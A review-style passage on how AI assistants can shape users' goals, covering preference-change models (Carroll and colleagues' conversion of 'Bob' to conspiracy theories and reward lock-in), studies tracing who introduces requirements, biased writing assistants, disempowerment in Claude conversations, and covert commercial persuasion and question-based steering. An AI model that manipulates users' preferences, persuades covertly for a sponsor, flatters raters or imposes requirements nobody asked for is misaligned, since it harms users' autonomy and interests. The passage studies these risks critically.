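Some philosophers reply that testimony from people who have had the experience can be enough. Paul's own solution is to choose by "revelation", that is, by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this overlooks a person's practical identity and moral reasons. For example, the receptionist may owe her father time that a nursing course would take up, however curious she is about nursing. Paul's problem doesn't affect every goal suggestion, since a person can find out whether they like running by going for two runs in a week.

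### Learning to want something

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) argues that people can work towards values they do not yet have, and that values do not change only when existing values require it or when something happens to a person. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting family in Hungary because her relatives cooked meat and she valued being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation, since she already had the value that the change served. When she began a doctorate in classics, however, she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She gradually came to see what was good about the subject by translating thousands of pages and learning Italian so that she could study spoken Latin in Rome, a process she calls aspiration. She counts such a change as a person's own work because the person responds to what they take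 to be reasons for becoming different.

Aspirants often need help. Callard writes that university teachers are trying to help students "learn to want something", or to want it more. She thinks it would be disrespectful to treat students like young children, whose parents and teachers decide what is good for them. But it would also be a mistake to treat them as customers who already know what they want, since they come to university partly to find out.

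Callard's account allows an assistant to suggest a goal that doesn't follow from a user's present preferences, provided the user does the work of finding out what the goal is worth. But the account can't show that the goal is good, because Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better. A person can put the same kind of work into a bad goal, for example by studying conspiracy theories for years with great patience and a growing sense of insight.

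Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that aspiration needs a special theory. Callard argues that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which combine something that appeals to them now with a value they don't yet fully grasp. For instance, a music student may listen to a symphony partly for a good grade and partly for the music. Katsafanas once hated running, but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. Running then became easier, he noticed more to enjoy, and he came to love it for its own sake. He thinks ordinary reasons explain each stage.

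If Katsafanas is right, an evaluator could check whether a person had good enough reasons for each step instead of judging the whole change at once. But an assistant can give a fair reason for every step and still choose which steps to propose. A user might sensibly agree to each one and end up with a goal they would have refused at the start, so the evaluator also has to look at the sequence.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew starts from his own long indecision about adopting a child. He suggests that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. In the book this essay introduces, he recommends choosing by a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves.

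The result depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose the receptionist rates retraining at −4 compared with staying where she is, and the nurse she would become rates it at +10. With equal weights the average is +3, so she should retrain. If her present self gets 80% of the weight, the average is −1.2 and she should stay. But if an assistant could make the future nurse enthusiastic enough to rate retraining above +16, the average would favour retraining again. Averaging is a reasonable way for a person to settle a conflict between selves, but it offers little protection when someone else can influence what one of those selves will want.

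### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model for that situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step, an AI system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total score. In this standard model the reward function stays the same, as if people never changed their minds.

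A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) drops that assumption. It has five parts:

- A set of states, S, which describe the world outside the person, such as whether the receptionist has applied to a nursing college.
- A set of cognitive states, Θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A set of actions, A, that the system can take. In most of the examples, one of them is to do nothing.
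- A transition function, T, which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. This is where the system's influence on the person enters the model.
- A family of reward functions, R_θ, with one for each cognitive state θ.

Each reward function can score any step, even one the person takes in a different cognitive state. The receptionist can already judge her possible life as a nurse, and if she becomes a nurse, she can judge her years at the front desk.

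A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state if it has the highest expected total reward when that state's reward function is used to score every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. In that case, someone has to decide which states' reward functions to use before the best policy can be calculated.

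Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't resolve whose judgement should count. They say this approach either adopts the scores of whichever self is present at each step, without defending that choice, or leaves the choice open.

In the model, changes in reward also include more than most people would call changes in preference. Methods that learn what people want from their behaviour can't reliably tell a new desire from a new belief or a bad mood, so a cognitive state includes all three. An evaluator with access to the person should try to separate them, because a receptionist who has only learned what nurses earn may want the same things as before.

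### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The system should never show him the theories if judged by his natural preferences, even at times when he believes them, but should always show them if judged by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, even at times when he doesn't. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

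Suppose the system maximises the scores that Bob gives at the time. He starts in his natural state and scores the first influencing step at −100. He is then a conspiracy theorist and scores each further one at +100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

In another example with the same mathematics, doing nothing scores 10 a step, or 10H over H steps. Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. Influence therefore scores higher whenever H exceeds 2. Most of Bob's scores really are favourable, so the system can reach this result without misreading him or ignoring his wishes.

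Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the scores are right, concluding that conversion makes Bob's life better overall assumes that a person's scores can be added up over time and that one self's points can be compared with another's. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting the natural Bob protect himself with a much lower score for conversion doesn't help either, because the converted Bob can raise his own scores in response, and neither has any reason to stop. The researchers chose scores they thought people like Bob might plausibly report, so the example shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

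Letting the initial Bob score everything is at best a partial remedy, because the result depends on his state when the system learns his preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one and draw him back in if he loses interest by chance, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because while he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one.

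Optimising for the initial self can also change a person into someone who dislikes the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into a character, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to write poetry even if it makes him unhappy. He doesn't pursue it until an assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it is optimising for his initial self, who wanted to be a poet. In Parfit's original case, the ambition fades, and there is no assistant or unhappy poet.

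### Eight notions of alignment

Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it acts as people want it to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this definition precise when people's wants can change. The table shows what a system would do under each if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts as an ambitious man who isn't writing.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
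| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, but the system may not alter how he would have changed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
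| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is probably the most dangerous of the eight, because the only check on the system is the opinion of a person it has already influenced. The system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, since only the converted Bob would score it. Still, there is a sensible reason to use final reward, since people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues say it resembles the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a model for flattering the raters.

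Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed anyway. But those preferences may themselves favour harmful influence, as Derek's do, and the system can't aim for anything better than the path the person was already on. If the receptionist would have stayed in hotel work, the calculation leaves out the scores she would have given as a nurse.

Myopic reward prevents a system from planning to change a person's goals gradually, but some unwanted influence is rewarded immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only its next reward will choose it. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right self to judge by, but the designer doesn't know how to do that. Even a well-chosen self might approve of actions that turn the person into someone else.

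The constrained version of real-time reward errs in the opposite direction. It requires each possible change in a person's cognitive states to be as likely with the system as without it. A tutor or a therapy chatbot could hardly do its job under that rule.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is more promising because it permits influence that every self welcomes. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every self the person could become to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

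This gives every possible self a veto, which leaves inaction as the only acceptable option for both Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good actions, its developers should consider whether to build it at all. That advice seems right for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but the veto rule would also forbid much good teaching. For example, a student bored by Greek at seventeen could veto a course they would treasure at thirty.

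### Identical numbers for a bad influence and a good one

In the other example, a woman called Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at +100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Diana's case has the same possible actions, scores and transitions as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but Bob's system to leave him alone.

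Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to work out the right answer from the mathematical structure alone. They imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two cases. If the system should follow Bob's natural self and Diana's energetic self, any general rule that uses only the structure will give the wrong answer in at least one case. The model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. To fix this, the designer would have to know which missing facts matter and obtain them for every kind of influence an assistant might have. People also don't fully agree about Diana. She may need rest, and a trainer that ignores her refusals may be failing to respect her autonomy.

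Before-and-after ratings alone therefore can't show an evaluator whether an assistant corrupted or educated someone. The evaluator also has to know how the change came about, which the tests of hidden influence, respect for reasons and exploited weakness examine. A drama student who learns to love Greek tragedy through a year of reading and argument may report the same change in enthusiasm as one whose assistant praised every mention of Sophocles and ignored everything else.

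Later papers have extended the problem more than they have solved it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences, so a system that satisfies the preferences they express may be respecting their agency or may have gained their compliance by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that society's values also change, through cultural drift and between generations. It criticises personalised assistants for taking a user's current preferences as a fixed target, and cites Kanwal and Tran, who want researchers to study how people form values over the long term. These papers don't establish which self an evaluator should believe, but they do support following people over time.

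### Practical substitutes

Nobody can list all the people a user might become, so evaluators and designers need something simpler to check.

Requiring a person's approval in advance protects them from later influence, which suits someone who expects to be tempted. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her first instruction but overrules an adult who may have changed her mind for good reasons. Advance approval also can't cover a specific new goal, because the user would have to hear the suggestion before approving it. But an assistant can ask whether a user wants suggestions about their career, and how hard it may press them.

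Approval on full information seems fairer because it depends on what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to philosophers such as Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer would have to be omniscient. No user is omniscient, so someone has to guess what the informed user would say, and a developer may guess in favour of its own product. Paul's argument raises a further difficulty, because some of the missing information comes only from living the new life, and by then the person judging has changed. A weaker version is still useful, in which an assistant tells the receptionist about pay and night shifts without claiming to know what she would decide if she knew everything.

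Waiting before asking for a person's approval removes some passing influences. Parfit describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, then changing his mind when the moment arrives. Preferences can reverse like this because people give extra weight to what is about to happen. A week's delay would also let the receptionist recover from a bad evening with a hotel guest.

A pause works best if the assistant doesn't mention the goal during it. It would work on Bob, who returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing, but it would miss a conversion that lasted longer than the pause. The later answer also isn't always the better one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about changes in moral judgements rather than personal goals, separates changes that reflect well-formed views from those an AI system should perhaps ignore, and concludes that one needs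 to know what caused the change. If the receptionist drops the idea of nursing after a week, she may have thought it through or just been too tired to think about it.

If we judge a change of goal by its reversibility, we only have to ask whether the person can go back, not which self is right. This is attractive for early steps towards a large goal. But an action is easier to reverse than a preference. The receptionist can leave nursing college in the first month, though she may no longer care about hotel work. A preference can be locked in even if the only thing keeping the person from leaving is that they don't want to. A strict rule of reversibility would also exclude having children, which many parents consider the best thing they ever did.

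These checks work better together because they fail in different circumstances. If the receptionist agreed to hear career suggestions, still likes the idea after a quiet week and can withdraw without losing much, an evaluator has fairly good grounds for accepting her judgement. The assistant could also suggest that she volunteer on a ward for a few days before she applies, so that she learns first-hand what no description of nursing could teach her. Even a few days could change what she wants, as one step did for Bob, but she would be responding to patients and nurses as well as to the assistant.

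## Tracing who introduced a goal in a conversation

To find out how a person's goals changed, an evaluator can start by identifying who brought each goal into the conversation. Asking the person is unreliable because people are bad at remembering this. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot, and a week later they had to say which. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

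Users often develop a goal that the assistant first suggested. A novelist who spends a year rebuilding a book around an assistant's plot twist may sincerely remember inventing the twist. A conversation log is therefore better evidence of who introduced a goal than the user's memory.

### How CoTrace assigns credit

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called CoTrace that works from such logs. It represents a goal as g = (o, R), where o is the desired outcome and R is a set of requirements, each of which one can check with a yes or a no. Language models do most of the reading and judging, in four stages:

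1. **Outcomes and actions.** A model splits each message into actions, the smallest things a speaker does in it, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. It links each action to an outcome that the two parties are working towards and gives the action a role. A "shaper" action proposes or changes a goal or requirement, an "executor" action carries one out, and anything else is "other".
2. **Requirements.** For each outcome, the model lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted them, and when. A remark counts only if the speaker treats it as binding, so "maybe somewhere with a view" doesn't create a requirement.
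3. **Influence.** A program discards earlier turns that are too different in meaning from the turn in which a requirement first appeared. The model then scores the remaining actions. An action that operates on the requirement itself has a direct connection and scores 4 or 5. One that only provides context for it has an indirect connection and scores 1 to 3. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appears score 5.
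4. **Contribution.** The program adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

The formula for the last stage is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] × I(a → r).

Here p is a speaker, ρ is a role and r is a requirement, and the sum runs over every action a that p performed. The first factor is 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 if it doesn't. The second, I(a → r), is the action's influence score. Adding the results for all of an outcome's requirements gives each speaker's total as shaper and as executor.

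### A worked example

Suppose Nadia tells an assistant that her parents are visiting Lisbon for a day and that the plan must involve very little walking. The assistant asks about the evening and mentions that many visitors enjoy a fado concert. Nadia replies that the evening must include one. The assistant then says that the plan also needs an hour's rest after lunch, and writes an itinerary.

Nadia created the limit on walking, which earns her 5 points as shaper. She also created the requirement for a concert, but the assistant's remark prompted it, and a judge might give that indirect connection 3 points. The assistant created the requirement for a rest in response to what Nadia had said about walking.

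| Requirement | Nadia's shaping | Assistant's shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Very little walking | 5 | 0 |
| A fado concert | 5 | 3 |
| An hour's rest after lunch | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |
| Share | 62% | 38% |

The itinerary meets all three requirements, so the assistant also gets 15 points as executor, and Nadia gets none.

If we had counted only who stated each requirement, we would have missed the assistant's part in the concert. But Nadia still outscores the assistant on the concert by 5 to 3, even though she might never have thought of fado. Those numbers come from the scoring scale and don't estimate what she would have planned alone. Each requirement also has the same maximum score per action, however much it matters to the family. If the assistant had added four more requirements about tickets and taxis, at 5 points each, its share would have risen to 68% without much change to the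 day.

### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from ShareChat, a public collection of chats with several companies' assistants. Almost half were about writing, and the rest were about programming, data analysis and planning. Depending on the task, the models did 11–26% of the goal shaping and 96–99% of the execution.

The models seldom set the overall outcome. They contributed more to sub-tasks and most to individual requirements, such as technical constraints and checks that a program works correctly. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did, but in writing and planning, the users still introduced far more.

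Influence on details isn't always minor, as the student's thesis chapter for a widely read journal showed. CoTrace records who introduced a requirement, but not how many options that requirement ruled out.

Users also stated more and more requirements that something from the assistant had prompted. Kim and colleagues identified 11 patterns of indirect influence, which run in both directions and fall into four groups:

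- One party gives a broad goal or hints at a preference, and the other turns it into a specific requirement.
- One party provides a draft, a plan or some background, and the other reacts by adding a requirement.
- One party reveals a problem or a complication, and the other adds a requirement to fix or simplify things.
- One party offers options, asks for a recommendation or invites a next step, and the other fills in the specifics.

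They then sorted 60 requirements by hand to see how common each group was. Of the 30 that users stated under an assistant's influence, 18 were reactions to a draft, a plan or background information. Of the 30 that assistants stated under a user's influence, 14 made a broad goal or implied preference specific, and 11 followed a request or an invitation. The sample is small, and seven of the 60 didn't clearly fit any group.

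Reacting to a draft can be a good way for people to find out what they want. Someone who dislikes a packed itinerary may realise for the first time that they want a free afternoon. This is ideation if the draft helps them clarify their own preferences, but the draft also determines what they react to.

### Chat assistants and autonomous agents

Kim and colleagues found that chat assistants shaped goals more than autonomous agents did, even though agents choose their own steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Chat assistants created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, compared with 5% for agents. The figures were 47% and 6% in data analysis, and 38% and 18% in planning.

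These logs came from different datasets, so the users and their tasks may also have differed. Kim and colleagues therefore ran 288 simulations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. In half of them, the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool, and in the other half it could act without one. Assistants contributed 42.9% of the requirements when they had to send a message first and 24.5% when they didn't. Assistants that didn't have to send a message first mostly sent messages afterwards to report what they had done.

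The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents leave more decisions to users, because CoTrace counts only stated goals and requirements. If an agent books a hotel near the station without discussing it, the agent has chosen the location, but the log may contain no requirement about it. For a product such as OpenAI's dots, which can complete next steps as well as suggest them, an evaluator should also examine the record of actions.

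The simulated user's behaviour made an even larger difference. Assistants created 31% of the requirements in the ordinary condition, 51% when the user asked open questions and invited suggestions, and 70% when the user was vague. In one example, the user mentioned two mathematical problems that might be relevant to a review of related work. The assistant then required the review to be a single flowing narrative with no subheadings, which the user hadn't asked for. A real person might have objected to this requirement or missed it.

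The extra requirements didn't clearly improve the work. The number of requirements created in a session was almost uncorrelated with output quality (−0.002). Assistants satisfied 75% of their own requirements and 63% of the users', but much of that difference came from requirements the assistants introduced and fulfilled in the same turn.

### Ten people see their own contributions

Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan a day out for their visiting parents with a chatbot. Participants rated how much they and the chatbot had contributed, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated the contributions again. Their average rating of their own contribution fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

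That fall was in participants' ratings of how much they had done to execute the goal. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goal changed by 1 point on average, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating rose by only 0.2. Their ratings of how much the chatbot had shaped it changed by 1.6 points on average, and the average rating fell by 0.4. The analysis therefore changed individual participants' views of who had shaped the goal, but as a group they didn't come to think the chatbot had shaped more of it.

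The questionnaire also blurred the distinction between choosing a goal and executing it. Its example of executing a goal was deciding where to go or not to go, which many people would call choosing what the trip should include. The 1.8-point fall may partly reflect a changed view of who made the choices.

Nine of the ten participants said the tool helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's options. That is a serious omission for a tool used to study goals, because in ideation the user should be the one who chooses. The study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. Such displays could still be a useful design feature.

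### What attribution can and can't establish

CoTrace depends on a language model's judgement. One of the researchers checked 532 goals, requirements and influence labels that the tool had extracted, and accepted between 92% and 97% of each kind. The check did not cover anything the tool had missed. In some of the errors, CoTrace gave the user the main credit when the assistant had turned a broad goal into a specific requirement, so its figure for the assistants' share may be somewhat too low.

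Different judges can also give different results. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced the usual judge, GPT-5.2, the actions underlying the two models' requirements overlapped by 70%. With a small Llama model, the overlap was only 28%, and Llama traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, while GPT-5.2 traced 37%. Still, the main findings usually held when Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the judge's labels. CoTrace is therefore more reliable for identifying broad patterns than for deciding whether a particular student did 55% or 65% of the shaping.

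Kim and colleagues also limited their sample to conversations that involved sustained collaboration on one of the four kinds of task, which leaves out quick questions and most personal advice. The models whose versions are known, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

Newer data show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, including what counted as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a study in which Stanford researchers analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them, and more than half involved delegating work that affects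 other people or is hard to undo. Both studies used Claude to classify conversations with Claude, and neither traced individual requirements as CoTrace does.

Even perfect attribution wouldn't show whether an assistant steers people. An assistant could do 90% of the shaping for a thousand travellers and send each of them somewhere different that suits them, while another did only 5% but always used it to add the same hotel chain. To detect steering, an evaluator has to compare many conversations with a baseline. In the hotel receptionist's case, a log could show that the assistant was the first to mention nursing, but not whether a nursing college had paid for the suggestion.

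### How other people's words become one's own ideas

CoTrace shows that users build on what assistants offer. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens from moment to moment. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with a GPT-3-based assistant that they had instructed to favour one side. The assistant offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with a biased writing assistant, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

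Participants said in interviews that suggestions often appeared before they had worked out their next point. Writers pause to think, and the assistant showed them a finished sentence during those pauses. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

When participants saw a suggestion, they asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than deciding what to say. Many accepted sentences that merely didn't contradict their views, and several admired the writing. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

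After accepting a suggestion, writers made it their own by changing the wording or adding examples from their lives. One participant deleted "overall" from a claim that social media is, overall, good for society, but kept the rest. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Bhat and colleagues call this process reactive writing.

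The larger set of sessions fits this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about that topic by 3.97. When the researchers counted only the words people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

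Those ratios probably overstate the assistant's effect, because its suggestions depended on what the writer had already typed. Someone about to discuss addiction anyway was more likely to see a suggestion about it. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI did, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

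Participants nevertheless felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. One participant noticed moving away from an initially neutral position and was comfortable with that because they could always go back. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take a user's sense of control as evidence that an assistant had little influence.

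This evidence is about topics and opinions in essays that took about four minutes to write. A topic is closer to a goal than an opinion is, because it determines what someone writes about, but nobody had to pursue it afterwards. The assistant was also deliberately biased and hard to ignore. A chatbot that waits for a question should interrupt people less, although a student who asks it for project ideas before thinking of any may end up in much the same position as the participants. To trace this kind of influence, a log has to include the suggestions people saw and rejected.

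### When people hand over the decision

Some users want the assistant to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Neither changing their behaviour nor deferring to someone else counts by itself.

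In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort their beliefs by misleading them about their suitability for other work. It might distort their value judgements by leading them to put job titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value. It might also distort their actions, if they send a cover letter it drafted that leaves out their real motives. Distorting value judgements comes closest to changing a goal, though an unexamined draft can also commit someone to a goal.

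A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, the rating is none if the assistant helps the user clarify their own values, and severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant.

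Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential for each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about education and careers, the category most likely to include suggestions like the receptionist's.

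The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and someone whose values have shifted may not realise it.

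Most of these users asked for direction with questions such as "what should I do?" and seldom argued with the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later said things like "it wasn't me". Tests that look for hidden influence would miss many of these cases, since the users had openly asked for the words they sent. A better question here is whether the assistant helped them work out what they wanted or simply told them.

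The rates are approximate. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can mean rating a mild case as moderate. The study also analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't track how a person's goals changed over months.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were giving feedback or because users had become more willing to discuss personal matters. Conversations with this potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually become distorted, but above average when users had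 adopted false beliefs. Similarly, Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example gives high scores once he believes the conspiracy theories.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were, so training on those scores alone would probably do little to prevent them.

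## Measuring how presentation and argument change choices and opinions

Conversation logs can't show whether the receptionist would have thought of nursing without the assistant. To measure how much difference a suggestion makes, researchers decide at random who receives it, so that the two groups are alike on average. They have often done this with purchases, opinions and everyday choices, but seldom with goals.

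### Defaults, order, number and wording

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. In a second group, where people were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed.

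The question was hypothetical and changing the answer took almost no effort, so laziness probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A default can also look like a recommendation, and people can feel a loss when they give up something they already have. All three explanations could apply to an assistant that puts two runs in next week's calendar and offers to remove them.

The order of options affects choices because people often stop looking once they find something good enough. The effect of the number of options is less predictable. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a stall with six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a stall with 24. But when Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of offering more options was close to zero.

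Wording can reverse a choice even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as leading to 400 certain deaths. An assistant also has to choose how to word each goal it mentions, and could describe the same goal as "three years of study" or "qualified by 2030".

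### The dispute over nudges

Researchers disagree about how well choice architecture works on average. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between the average scores of people who were nudged and people who weren't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At d = 0.43, the average nudged person scores higher than about two-thirds of those who weren't nudged.

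Mertens and colleagues saw signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied with *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They averaged over several statistical models of the bias, and the estimated average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They also noted that the effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average is near zero.

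DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining all the trials, published or not, that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. The 126 trials had 23 million participants. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Publication bias, made worse by small samples, could account for the difference.

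The government trials are the best guide to what an ordinary nudge achieves, but they mostly tested letters, emails and redesigned forms, so they provide little evidence about defaults. An average of the effects of reworded letters and automatic enrolment is also of limited use for assessing a particular design. The main lesson for evaluators is to distrust large effects from small published studies, including studies of AI assistants.

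### Placement and persuasion in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the effects of order and persuasion in one shopping task. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive after the study. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

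| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Placement made little difference in either interface, but persuasion had a very large effect. The labels lowered the rate of choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which could have been due to chance. Hiding the persuasion weakened its effect, but twice as many people still chose sponsored books as would be expected by chance.

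Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups, so people valued books that a chatbot had promoted to them about as much as others valued theirs. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups. Asking people only whether they were happy with their book would not have revealed that the chatbot had influenced their choice.

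### Steering with questions

A conversational assistant can also influence a user's choice through the questions it asks. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), who did this work largely at Google Research, model this mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. Their model has n items, each with one value to the user and another to the assistant's owner. The assistant knows only the owner's values. At first, the user doesn't know what each item is worth to them, but can sense the average value of a group. Each question divides the remaining items into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to them, until one item is left.

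Suppose Tomasz asks an assistant how to spend his free evenings. He would value learning Portuguese at 9, a photography course at 6, a choir at 4 and a running club at 1. The assistant's owner earns a commission on the photography course. If the assistant asks, "Would you like a photography course, or something else?", Tomasz compares the course's 6 with the average of the other three options, (9 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 4.7. He therefore takes the course, though he would have valued Portuguese more.

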